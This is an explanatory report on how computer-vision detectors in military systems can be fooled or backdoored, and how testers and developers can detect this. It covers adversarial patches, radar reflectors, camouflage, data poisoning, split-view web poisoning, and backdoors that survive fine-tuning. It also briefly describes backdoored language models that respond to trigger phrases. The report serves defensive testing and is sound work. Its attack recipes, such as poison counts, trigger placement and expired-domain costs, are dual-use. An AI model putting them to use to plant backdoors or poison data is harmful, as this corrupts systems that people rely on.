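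Zhang and colleagues then extrapolated to a surveillance aircraft watching from 25,000 feet up and 250 kilometres away. They concluded that an enemy would need patches at least the size of a football field, which could protect only sites and equipment that rarely move. They also recommended running detectors on enlarged and reduced copies of each frame, since a patch that works at one scale is unlikely to work at all of them.

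### Reflectors against radar

A printed patch does not affect radar. Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from the echoes of pulses that a moving aircraft sends out sideways, so it works at night and through vegetation. To alter the image, an enemy has to send extra energy back to the receiver. A cheap device for this is a corner reflector, three metal plates joined at right angles, which returns the pulse toward its source and shows up as a bright spot.

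Zhang and colleagues tested reflectors in simulation. They trained a detector to find and name ten types of military vehicle, using public radar images of the vehicles set in larger landscapes. It reached a mean average precision of 57 percent. They then computed the echo of a reflector one foot wide and added it to the centre of each vehicle, which lowered the score to 32 percent. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. After they retrained the detector on images with centred reflectors, it scored 56 percent on vehicles that carried them.

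The recovery may not carry over to other reflectors or positions, because the retraining and the test used the same kind of reflector in the same position. An enemy could use a larger reflector or several. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, but they expect that enough reflectors could completely obscure a scene. They still consider reflectors a poor way to hide, since a cluster of bright spots would give an analyst reason to send a camera.

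### Attack drones come much closer

RAND judged that such attacks pose less risk than academic work implies. This view is well supported for the case RAND studied, a search from long range for a valuable target, with people reviewing the detections. An attack drone flies all the way to its target, and at a closing speed of 25 metres a second it spends its last 1.2 seconds within 30 metres, where a one-metre patch is large and sharp. But the operator or the software has usually already chosen the target from further away, where the patch was a few blurred pixels. A patch on a truck is therefore more likely to interfere with the final tracking than with the first detection.

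Newer experiments cover these shorter distances, with mixed results. Shrestha and colleagues placed their decal on vehicle roofs in a simulated city and viewed it from a drone's height. Against one pixel-labelling model that they knew fully, the attack succeeded 69 percent of the time from 19 to 30 metres, 18 percent from 30 to 40 metres and 4 percent from 50 to 63 metres. Each figure rests on fewer than 70 views of three vehicles. The decal never worked from more than 60 degrees off the vertical, and it would be barely visible to the camera of a drone approaching at a shallow angle.

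The four object detectors in the same study were much harder to fool. They missed at most 7 percent of the vehicles that carried a decal, and much of that effect came from having any object on the roof. For example, one detector missed 5.3 percent of vehicles with the computed decal and 4.9 percent with an ordinary-looking decal of the same size.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report a far larger effect on a detector that started from COCO weights, as a military developer's detector might. Digital roof patches cut its mean average precision from 56 to 6 percent. But a random pattern in the same place cut it to 20 percent, so covering the roof accounts for 36 of the 50 points lost. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the computed patterns, but their random-pattern control doesn't support that on this measure.

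Woo and Lee also give results for printed patches filmed from about 40 and 60 metres (130 and 200 feet). A patch on a vehicle's roof reduced the detector's average confidence to between 20 and 34 percent of its normal level at the lower height, and to between 21 and 75 percent at the greater height. They credit these figures to *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), so the evidence predates their own work. It still counts against treating 100 feet as a general limit. But lower confidence doesn't always mean a missed vehicle, and the field figures include no random patch for comparison.

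In digital tests, strips laid on the ground around a car reduced the detector's confidence more than a roof patch did, but in the field the roof patch was generally more effective. Woo and Lee suggest that small errors of placement and viewpoint make the strips less effective, while a roof patch moves with the car.

An enemy can also camouflage the whole vehicle. *ComplicitSplat* (2025) tested a camouflaged car in rendered overhead scenes, and average precision fell at every height from 12 to 30 metres. At 30 metres it dropped from 0.37 to 0.16, although 0.37 is already a weak score for an uncamouflaged car. In another simulation, *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) found that camouflage worked less well from low angles, where the detector could still see the tyres. A drone that attacks from the side may therefore be slightly harder to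 fool.

A patch may also transfer poorly to other detectors. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) tested a patch on the hulls of uncrewed boats. The attacker had full knowledge of two detectors, which missed 18 and 23 percent of the boats they had detected without the patch. A detector of a different type missed only 5 to 8 percent. Each rate comes from fewer than 40 images. The patch hid some boats but never made a detector label one as harmless.

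None of these experiments filmed a full-size vehicle from an attacking drone during its final approach. *SABER*, a description by the US defence research agency DARPA of its programme for testing battlefield AI, states that nobody has demonstrated adversarial attacks in operational settings. RAND and DARPA rely on similarly thin evidence, but RAND rates the risk as low while DARPA calls it largely unknown. DARPA's position is the safer one for attack drones at short range.

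### Tyres on bombers and stripes on trucks

Russian forces have used simpler methods in the field. Libertad Digital's *Rusia resucita un truco de la I Guerra Mundial* (2026) reports that in August 2023 satellite images revealed used tyres on the wings and fuselages of Tu-95MS bombers at the Engels-2 air base. According to RFE/RL, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. In the quoted remarks, Moore was speaking about models in general and didn't say whether any missile missed, but Libertad Digital presents the remarks as official confirmation that the tyres confused Ukrainian cruise missiles.

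In late May 2026, Ukrainian channels posted pictures of KamAZ and Ural trucks painted with black and white stripes. RFE/RL later described a truck with a swirling pattern, which suggests that crews were trying out designs. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that the paint makes a truck look unlike the images in the classifier's training set. The developer would then need thousands of pictures of painted trucks to retrain the classifier, and the crews could change the paint again afterward.

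Other analysts doubt that the stripes help. In UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны*, Ukrainian experts object that First World War navies designed "dazzle" paint to mislead optical rangefinders, and that machine vision works on entirely different principles. This is true, but it doesn't answer Humphreys, whose argument depends only on gaps in the training data. The Ukrainian outlet Defence Express, quoted in Aktuálně.cz's *Proč ruské Kamazy vypadají jako zebry?*, raises a more serious objection. It argues that a human operator usually makes the final decision and would recognise a striped truck, or might not notice the stripes at all through a thermal camera. According to an Economist article republished by Infobae, people still fly most combat drones, but software is likely to take over more of the work.

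Nobody has published a measurement of how well the stripes work, such as detection rates for the same truck with and without them. The photographs show that crews painted trucks, and the experts explain why the paint could matter. Brave1's spokesman told RFE/RL that Ukraine keeps adapting but declined to give specifics.

There is also no public sign that anyone computed the stripes against a particular model. Unfamiliar paint can cause errors in any model whose training images lack it, even if the painter knows nothing about the detector. The remedy is to add images of the paint to the training set. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a countermeasure to an attack on an AI system takes days to weeks, and installing it as a software update takes hours. A computed pattern instead exploits the features that a model relies on, so more varied photographs of trucks may not remove the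 weakness.

A tester can't tell from appearance alone whether a pattern was computed to fool a detector. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) describes computed patterns that resemble ordinary woodland, urban or desert camouflage but reduce the detection of people by several recent versions of YOLO. A tester can compare a suspicious pattern with a version that has the same colours but shuffled pieces. If the shuffled version fools the detector equally well, the more likely cause is that the pattern is unfamiliar or simply covers part of the target.

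Decoys are meant to make a detector report a false target rather than miss a real one. Russia has painted outlines of aircraft and submarines at its bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete, according to RFE/RL. RAND left decoys out of its experiments, and there seems to be no public figure for how often detectors classify a painted outline as an aircraft. A flat painting casts no shadow and gives off no engine heat, so a test with a single colour camera could overstate the danger to a system with other sensors.

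### Setting up a fair field test

The tester should first establish the distances at which the system must detect a vehicle, lock onto it and follow it to impact, then work out how many pixels the vehicle covers at each distance. A simulator can cover many conditions cheaply. *R-PGA* (2026) used 240 combinations of six kinds of weather, four distances from 5 to 20 metres and ten camera angles. The tester can then film the worst cases and a few typical ones with real vehicles.

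Scale models are a reasonable intermediate step. By the pixel formula, a 1:24 toy car photographed from one metre covers as many pixels as the real car from 24 metres. But the toy can't reproduce haze, engine vibration or the motion of a diving drone. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports success rates of 66 to 73 percent on a 1:18 model, lower than in simulation, and attributes the drop mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes.

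A supplier's report should state exactly what a "physical" test involved. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports 100 percent success in a physical test, but the researchers used only a few samples, projecting images onto 3D-printed scenes and photographing them with a phone.

Each field run needs to include the bare vehicle, the vehicle with the computed pattern, and the vehicle with a plain or random sheet of the same size as the pattern. The bare vehicle shows how many misses come from viewing conditions. In the boat tests, for example, motion blur and low camera angles caused the detector to miss some boats that carried no patch. The plain or random sheet shows how many misses come from covering the vehicle with anything.

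A weak attack makes a model seem more robust than it is, both in the field and on a computer, so the tester should confirm that the pattern works digitally before taking it outdoors. One of Shrestha and colleagues' attacks initially succeeded on 0.5 percent of vehicles, which made the target model look immune. After they corrected the computation, the rate rose to 5.9 percent.

A result of zero needs enough trials behind it. If an attack fails in all of n independent trials, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that its true success rate is below

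1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an attack fails in all 21 trials, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its success rate is 13.3 percent. Shrestha and colleagues report this bound for printed decals on die-cast cars, which never succeeded. The bound is too loose to show that printing weakened the attack, because the success rate in simulation was 12.1 percent. To bring the bound below 1 percent, a tester needs 299 failures in a row. Successive video frames of one truck are nearly identical, so a ten-second pass with 300 frames is closer to one trial than to 300.

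The test should include every sensor the system uses. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists colour cameras and lidar (a laser rangefinder that maps shapes) on the agency's ground vehicles, and colour and thermal cameras on its drone. The test attackers must consider several sensors, and DARPA will vary how much they know about the system. Paint that hides a truck from the colour camera may leave its heat and shape unchanged, but these help the system identify the truck only if the software compares the sensors' results.

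DARPA (2025) told prospective bidders that assessment of AI-enabled battlefield systems did not exist, and has since hired companies to develop it. Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million contract for assessment tools. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests on ground vehicles and rotary-wing aircraft, but gave no test results.

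## Checking the training images for poison

A field test is unlikely to reveal a backdoor if the tester doesn't know its trigger, but someone who has the training images can search them for poison. How hard the search is depends on what the attacker changed and how many images they had to alter.

### False labels and correct labels

In false-label poisoning, the attacker adds a trigger to some training pictures and edits their label files, which list a box and a class for each object, to match the error they want the detector to make. *ODPure* (2026) lists three such errors, which are a wrong class, a vanished object and an invented object. In *BadDet*, Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) produced all three by changing the class beside the trigger, deleting the box, or adding a box where there was no object. They trained two detectors on collections of everyday photographs, with "person" as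 the class to plant or hide.

| Planted error | Training images poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Invented object | 10% | 95–98% |
| Vanished object | 20% | 55–80% |
| Wrong class for the object beside the trigger | 30% | 59–88% |
| Wrong class for every object in the picture | 30% | 47–76% |

Making the detector report an object that isn't there is easiest, probably because it only has to memorise the trigger. To make the detector miss a person, the trigger has to outweigh all the features in the image that indicate a person.

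In correct-label poisoning, the attacker alters pictures but leaves the label files alone. In *Attacking by Aligning*, Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023) placed a small square of coloured noise only on the background of training pictures, so the detector learned to treat the square as background. It then failed to detect an object that carried the square. When they put the square on every hair dryer in the training set, the detector learned to report a hair dryer wherever it saw the square.

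They trained YOLOv3, an older detector, on 118,000 COCO images. With 5 percent of the images poisoned, the detector missed 92.6 percent of the marked objects, and with 1 percent poisoned, it missed 43.9 percent. Poisoning only 0.16 percent of the images, about 190, made it report the invented hair dryer 99.1 percent of the time. An untampered detector shown the same square never reported one. The poisoned detector's mean average precision on clean images fell only from 44.3 to 43.4, so an ordinary acceptance test would have missed the backdoor.

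According to *NT-ML* (2025), correct-label attacks on image classifiers are stealthier than false-label ones but succeed less often. The pattern is less clear for detectors. On YOLOv3 with COCO, Cheng and colleagues made 93.5 percent of marked objects vanish by poisoning 10 percent of the training images, while Chan and colleagues made 57 percent vanish by poisoning 20 percent. On Faster R-CNN, Cheng and colleagues reached 77 percent only after altering every training image, while Chan and colleagues reached 80 percent by altering 20 percent of them. The comparison is rough because Cheng and colleagues counted only objects at least five times as wide and as high as the trigger.

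An enemy can carry out correct-label poisoning by marking its own vehicles, for instance with the red star that the Modern War Institute at West Point suggests. If the enemy later painted over the star, a detector that had learned to rely on it might miss the vehicles. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) argues that the United States should itself covertly poison the training data of its adversaries' military AI.

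### TNO's experiment with military vehicles

The TNO study of cars, trucks and tanks is the only one of these experiments on military vehicles. In it, Liezenga and colleagues adapted the attack in the last row of the table above. They added a colourful square to the corner of some training images, relabelled every object in those images as a military truck, and fine-tuned pretrained YOLOv3 and YOLOv10 detectors on the resulting dataset. They repeated this with nine sizes of square, from 10 to 50 pixels wide.

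| Detector | Training images poisoned | F1 on clean images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | none | 94.2% | – |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 77.4–86.0% | 17.3–28.9% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 62.0–75.1% | 35.0–52.2% |
| YOLOv10 | none | 94.9% | – |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 87.9–92.2% | 5.2–10.0% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 79.9–86.1% | 17.3–39.4% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 64.6–76.7% | 37.1–49.5% |

The most successful attack had a success rate of 52.2 percent, but it also cut the detector's F1 score from 94.2 to 71.5 percent, a drop that any test on correctly labelled images would reveal. At 20 percent poison, the drop in F1 was small enough to be mistaken for the result of mediocre training, but the attack hardly worked.

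Even these success rates are probably too high. Liezenga and colleagues found that the poisoned detectors also labelled many clean objects as trucks, in many cases at least as often as objects in images with the square. A detector trained on a set in which every object in 30 or 40 percent of the images is labelled a truck will tend to overuse that label whether or not an image contains the square. The size of the square also had no consistent effect. The researchers conclude that the false labels seem to have caused the errors, rather than the square. The study shows that bad labels damage a military detector, but it is weak evidence that anyone can plant a working backdoor in one this way.

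It's also weak evidence that they can't. The collection has 1,456 images, so 20 percent of it is fewer than 300. If a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned images rather than their share, TNO used fairly few.

### Share or number

Models that learn from pictures and their captions can be poisoned through a far smaller share of their training data. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, trained such models on 3 million captioned pictures from the web. When 300 of the pictures, or 0.01 percent, carried a trigger and a misleading caption, the backdoor worked about half the time. Three poisoned copies of a particular picture made the model misclassify that picture 40 percent of the time.

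The best evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data comes from language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave the larger ones proportionally more clean text. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size produced gibberish after a trigger phrase, even though those documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. With 100 documents, the attack failed. Adding clean examples also did little to weaken the attack when the researchers fine-tuned an existing model to answer harmful requests after a trigger.

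Some attacks need more than 250 poisoned examples, though. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a backdoor in a language model that operates other software. The number of poisoned examples again determined whether the attack worked, but no run with fewer than 750 succeeded, and success became common only from about 1,000.

It's unclear how far these results carry over to detectors. Producing gibberish after a rare phrase is a simple response for a language model to learn, and the captioned pictures were collected from the web without human review. Poison that makes a detector label a clearly visible tank as a truck has to counteract the effect of thousands of correctly labelled examples.

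Detector studies also disagree. Cheng and colleagues' hair-dryer attack took about 190 poisoned images out of 118,000, which fits the language-model results well. *CIS-BA* (2025) found that success against YOLOv3 levelled off once about 0.9 percent of the training images were poisoned. But Chan and colleagues poisoned 30 percent of COCO, which is tens of thousands of images, and their whole-picture attack still changed fewer than half of the labels. *BadDet+* (2026) reports that existing attacks on detectors still fail in some cases even with much more poison. The kind of error the attacker wants seems to matter at least as much as the amount of poison.

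The studies by Liezenga, Chan and Cheng and their colleagues all varied the share of poisoned images in a collection of fixed size, so they can't show whether the backdoor depends on the number of poisoned images or on their share. Testing this would require keeping the number of poisoned images fixed and adding more and more clean ones to see whether the backdoor fades. Until somebody runs that experiment, a defender with a large collection should assume that a few hundred poisoned images might be enough, at least for invented objects.

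### Pictures that change after someone has checked them

Many of the largest image collections are lists of web addresses with captions, because the publishers lack the storage or the legal right to distribute the pictures. Each developer downloads the pictures separately, perhaps years after the publisher made the list. If the owner of a web domain stops paying for it, somebody else can register it and serve different pictures from the old addresses, so the developer trains on pictures that the publisher never saw. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this split-view poisoning.

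Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of the about 400 million captioned pictures it lists. To test the effect, they replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60 percent of the time. They also registered some expired domains, served no pictures from them, and logged the requests. Across the ten collections they studied, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack.

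Developers still download pictures this way. *Theia* (2026) describes collecting 100,000 pictures from a list with many dead links. The download program rejected incomplete files and error pages that looked like images, but a complete picture of the wrong thing would pass those checks.

A file hash closes this gap. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and with a secure method such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to make a different file with the same code. The publisher records each picture's hash when it makes the list, and the developer discards any download that doesn't match. The maintainers of six collections added hashes after Carlini and colleagues warned them. The most popular download program can now check hashes, but the developer has to switch the check on. Two older collections of faces had included hashes for years, but most of the download scripts people used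 didn't check them.

The check also discards many harmless pictures, because resizing or recompressing a picture changes its hash. Of the 3.3 million pictures in a 2018 collection called Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those still matched their hashes, so a developer who required a match would discard 62 percent of the pictures still available. Perceptual hashes tolerate small edits, but an attacker can craft a poisoned picture with the same perceptual hash as the original.

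Keeping copies of the pictures is simpler. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a collection whose maintainers store their own copies, which they can do because the pictures are out of copyright. A military developer who gathers a few thousand tank photographs from the web has enough storage to save each file, with its hash, on the day a labeller looks at it. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), issued jointly with other US and allied agencies, recommends using hashes and storing every permanently edited picture as a new entry with its changes documented. It also recommends signed records, which prove who made each change.

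A hash can show only that a file hasn't changed since somebody computed the hash. When the publisher of the COYO-700M collection released its list of pictures in 2022, at least 0.1 percent of them were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000. A hash computed on release day could therefore have been the hash of an attacker's replacement. Other collections copy websites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia, on a predictable schedule. An attacker can make a malicious edit just before the site is copied, and the edit stays in the copy even if a moderator repairs the live page minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this could affect 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia's articles. Here, as with the tank with the red star, the poison is in the original data, so every hash matches.

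### Inspecting samples and auditing labels

To find images that were bad from the start, somebody or something has to look at them. If a share r of the images is poisoned, the number that an inspector must draw at random to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)

| Poisoned share | Experiment that used this share | Images to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Liezenga and colleagues, lowest share | 14 |
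| 5% | Cheng and colleagues, vanished objects | 59 |
| 1% | Cheng and colleagues, vanished objects (weaker effect) | 299 |
| 0.16% | Cheng and colleagues, invented objects | 1,871 |
| 0.01% | Carlini and Terzis, captioned pictures | 29,956 |

An inspector would thus expose TNO's attack in an afternoon. The figures rest on the optimistic assumption that the inspector recognises a poisoned image on sight. Chan and colleagues found that an almost invisible trigger, blended into the image at a tenth of full strength, still caused every type of error they tested except making objects disappear.

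Random sampling also works poorly when the poison is concentrated in one class. In the hair dryer experiment, 300 images drawn at random from the whole collection would contain no poison 62 percent of the time. But anyone who looked at ten pictures of hair dryers would see the same odd square in all ten. The inspector should sample every class separately, starting with the rare ones. In a military collection, those may be the launchers and radars that matter most, and an attacker needs to alter only a few images to poison the whole class.

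In a label audit, a second person draws boxes on a sample of images without seeing the original labels, and the auditor compares the two versions to find false labels. The second labeller shouldn't work for the firm that supplied the original labels. Cheng and colleagues point out that a person can easily spot a label file that lists more or fewer objects than the picture shows. Honest labellers make mistakes too, so the auditor should look for errors that are all of the same kind. In the TNO experiment, every false label said "truck", so an auditor who checked only the objects labelled as trucks would have found the false labels sooner.

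A label audit can't find correct-label poisoning, because the labels are correct. Inspecting the images may not find it either, because the trigger can look ordinary. In *CIS-BA* it was a person holding an umbrella overhead, which a careful inspector would approve.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, found that poisoned pictures have unusually few close neighbours when a model trained on them arranges all the pictures by similarity. Standard outlier-detection programs could find them, though existing methods for detecting poisoned samples had failed. They also found an apparently accidental backdoor in the original Conceptual Captions collection, which a popular open model had already learned. The method suits models trained on captioned pictures and requires the training data.

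### Screening by reconstruction error

Liezenga and colleagues built AutoDetect, a screening program for people who have the images but don't want to train a detector on them first. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then tries to rebuild it. They trained the autoencoder on ordinary COCO photographs, so it rebuilds ordinary scenes well and strange patterns badly. The program measures the difference between the original and rebuilt pictures, averages it over every 25-by-25-pixel window, and keeps the highest average. It flags the picture if that value is above a chosen percentile of the window errors from a small set of known clean images. For the military collection, 99 clean images were enough, and one person can check that many by hand in about an hour.

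The researchers tested AutoDetect on three collections in which every image appeared twice, once clean and once with a 25-pixel square. They report the AUC, the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen poisoned image a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

| Method | COCO | TNO's military images | VOC2007 (everyday photographs) |
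|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.965 | 0.941 | 0.970 |
| TRACE | 0.924 | no figure | 0.939 |
| PAD | 0.633 | 0.902 | 0.725 |
| PaDiM | 0.637 | 0.538 | 0.555 |

PAD locates adversarial patches, and PaDiM finds defects in factory products. Three other factory-inspection methods did no better than guessing on COCO, so the researchers dropped them. The TRACE figures come from its own developers. The method examines how a trained detector responds to a picture, so it requires the detector as well as the data.

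These AUC figures overstate AutoDetect's performance, because the window was exactly as large as the square. With the same window on COCO, the AUC fell to 0.802 for 20-pixel squares, 0.527 for 15-pixel squares and 0.503 for 10-pixel squares. At 30 percent poison, the most successful attack on YOLOv10 used a 10-pixel square and the most successful one on YOLOv3 used a 15-pixel square, so Liezenga and colleagues' own results don't support their suggestion that such small squares may not matter because they might be too weak to poison a detector. Cheng and colleagues' hair dryer attack also worked 86 percent of the time with a 10-pixel trigger. A smaller window helps somewhat, raising the AUC to 0.831 for 15-pixel squares but only to 0.632 for 10-pixel ones. A careful tester would run the program with several window sizes and accept more false alarms.

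The researchers pasted all the squares in digitally and haven't tested photographs of real printed patterns. They expect AutoDetect to do poorly against poison that isn't a patch, which would include the man with the umbrella.

### What a threshold flags in 100,000 images

An AUC doesn't tell a developer how many images to throw away. For that, the developer needs a threshold and the error rates that go with it. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, AutoDetect sorted 95 percent of the half-poisoned VOC2007 images correctly. If it was equally good at both tasks, it caught 95 percent of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the clean ones. Real collections contain much less poison than half, which changes the result a great deal:

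| Poisoned images in 100,000 | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | Share of flagged images that are poisoned | Poisoned images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 19,000 | 4,000 | 83% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 950 | 4,950 | 16% | 50 |
| 160 | 152 | 4,992 | 3% | 8 |
| 10 | 9 or 10 | 5,000 | 0.2% | 0 or 1 |

The equal split between the two kinds of error is an assumption. A detector could also score 95 percent on that test by catching every poisoned image and wrongly flagging 10 percent of the clean ones. With 1,000 poisoned images in the collection, that would mean 9,900 false alarms instead of 4,950.

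Even a collection with no poison would produce about 5,000 flags, so the number of flags is poor evidence of an attack, and somebody has to look at the flagged images. At ten seconds an image, the 5,900 flagged images in the second row take about 16 hours, compared with 278 hours for the whole collection. The inspector should look for a pattern that recurs in unrelated scenes. If 152 of the flagged images carry the same square, it should stand out even among 5,000 clean images, but a tired inspector could easily miss ten poisoned images.

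Deleting every image the program flags would remove only 5 percent of the clean images, but those are the ones the autoencoder classed as unusual, and they may well include trucks with unusual paint, which the detector needs in its training data.

Nobody has measured how much this screening weakens a backdoor. Liezenga and colleagues leave retraining a detector on a screened collection to future work. In the second row, 50 poisoned images remain. Twice that many documents failed to poison Souly and colleagues' language models, but there is no established minimum for detectors.

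## Working out which hidden backdoors survive fine-tuning

People who download pretrained weights rarely get the training images, so they can't check them for poisoned examples. Fine-tuning might erase a backdoor that the publisher planted, because it changes the weights. Experiments suggest that it often weakens a backdoor without removing it, but few of these experiments resemble how a military developer would fine-tune a model.

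### Why clean images leave a backdoor in place

An acceptance test is unlikely to expose a backdoor with a rare trigger. If one field image in a million contains the trigger, a test set of 10,000 images has a 99 percent chance of containing none. Even if one got in, the error would lower the measured accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of an IARPA programme that began in 2020, argues that no single organisation can realistically vet all the public data and pretrained models it uses.

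Fine-tuning on clean images misses the backdoor for a similar reason. A typical unit in a neural network computes

a = max(0, w·x + b)

Here x is the list of values from the previous layer, w is the unit's weights, w·x is the sum of each value times its weight, and b is a constant. When w·x + b is below zero, the unit outputs zero, and a tiny change in the weights doesn't alter that. The gradient of the loss, ∂L/∂w, is therefore zero, and the training update leaves these weights unchanged. If a unit responds only to the trigger, it outputs zero for every clean image, so fine-tuning on clean images never adjusts its weights.

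Many training programs also shrink every weight slightly at each step, whether or not the images use it, but this is far too slow to help remove a backdoor. With a step size of 0.00005 and a shrinkage rate of 0.0001, the settings in one of the detector studies below, 10,000 steps would shrink an unused weight by about 0.005 percent.

Real backdoors are rarely this well separated from the rest of the network. Most units respond to many things, and some networks use activation functions that never reach exactly zero. Fine-tuning can also change the later layers, which turn the trigger's features into a wrong answer. The buyer usually replaces the head too. If a backdoor made the old head output "speed limit" and the new head only has classes for cars, trucks and tanks, the attacker may still cause errors but has probably lost control over which ones. Experiments are therefore needed to measure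 how much of a backdoor survives, which should depend on how many layers the buyer retrains.

### Early tests on traffic signs and shared encoders

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) ran an early test of this kind. They trained the network mentioned earlier, which classified a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed limit sign. Its accuracy on clean images was less than 1 percent below normal. They then reused it to build a classifier for Swedish traffic signs, which performed 25 percent worse on average when the trigger was in the picture.

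The transfer test is close to a real buyer's situation, because the new task had different classes and the retraining used clean data. But the attack was much weaker than the original backdoor. It made the Swedish classifier less reliable without letting the attacker choose its answers, and Gu and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success. The signs came from existing datasets, so the researchers presumably added the trigger to the image files instead of photographing it on Swedish signs.

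*BadEncoder* (2021) extended the attack to image encoders, which developers train on huge collections of unlabelled or captioned pictures and then reuse as feature extractors for many classifiers. The study found that a single backdoored encoder passed its backdoor to classifiers for several tasks at once, with high attack success rates and no loss of ordinary accuracy. This result held for a Google encoder pretrained on ImageNet and for CLIP, an OpenAI encoder pretrained on 400 million captioned pictures.

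It's unsurprising that the backdoor survived, because a developer who uses the encoder only as a feature extractor trains a new head and doesn't change the encoder's weights. The result is weaker evidence about what happens when a developer retrains every layer. The study also used image datasets, so it doesn't show whether a printed trigger would work in front of a camera.

### Backdoored object detectors

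Detectors are harder to backdoor than whole-image classifiers, and studies of detector backdoors often use measures that overstate an attack's success. *BadDet+* re-examined an attack by Chan and colleagues that makes a detector report the wrong class. On COCO, the detector reported the attacker's class for over 99 percent of marked objects, but it also still reported the correct class for 45 to 76 percent of them. In those cases, an operator would see two boxes on the same object, which is suspicious but less harmful than a single wrong box.

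*BadDet+* introduces an attack that assumes the attacker controls the whole training process and can change the loss as well as the data. A malicious publisher of pretrained weights has this control. On COCO, the attack made three detectors miss 97 to 98 percent of marked objects. On clean images, two of the detectors lost about 1 point of mean average precision and the third lost 6, but a buyer with no clean copy to compare against wouldn't know that accuracy had dropped.

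The researchers then tested four detectors on traffic signs, using a blue square as the trigger. They added the square digitally to one set of images, and also used an existing set of photographs in which real signs carried a physical trigger. These are the shares of marked signs that the detectors missed:

| Detector | Trigger added digitally | Trigger photographed on a real sign |
|---|---|---|
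| FCOS | 93.8% | 59.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.9% | 62.0% |
| DINO | 97.8% | 85.2% |
| YOLOv5 | 93.0% | 65.6% |

The trigger must explain nearly all of the 62 percent of photographed signs that Faster R-CNN missed. After an older attack, which largely failed to plant a backdoor in that detector, it missed only 0.5 percent of the photographed signs, so few of them are hard to detect in themselves. FCOS missed about 15 percent after the older attack, so a quarter of its misses may have nothing to do with the new backdoor.

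*BadDet+* also tested whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned the traffic-sign detectors on 50 or 100 clean images, ten times for each amount with different images. They used both ordinary fine-tuning and a variant developed as a defence against backdoors. Fine-tuning often weakened the backdoor, but in most cases the detectors still missed more than 40 percent of marked signs.

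This experiment tested fine-tuning as a repair, using the same classes and the same kind of images as before. A buyer who adapts a detector to tanks would typically use new classes and far more images (the TNO team had 1,456), so fine-tuning could disturb the backdoor more. But a buyer who freezes the backbone would disturb it less than these researchers did. The 40 percent is therefore a poor estimate of what would remain in a military detector, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

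*DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the trigger's position matters in a backdoor attack on DETR, a transformer-based detector. The trigger was an ordinary mug, used to make the detector label other objects as people. With a conventional backdoor, the attack succeeded 85 percent of the time when the mug was in the corner where the detector had seen it during training, but only 4 percent of the time when averaged over positions across the whole image. With the paper's own method, the figures were 85 and 83 percent. The score on clean images fell from 72.2 to 70.2.

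Given these results, a tester who suspects that a particular object is a trigger should try it in many positions in the test images, because placing it in only one corner could miss a conventional backdoor completely. Size also matters, since in one of Liu and colleagues' preliminary tests, a trigger that worked 87 percent of the time at its original size worked less than 10 percent of the time at a fifth of that width.

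Liu and colleagues call their attack practical, but they photographed only the mug, from several angles, and pasted it into COCO images, so it didn't share the lighting, haze or blur of the scene. They assume victims will download the backdoored detector for their own applications, but they didn't test whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning.

The two studies poisoned between 30 and 70 percent of their training images, which a buyer of finished weights would never see.

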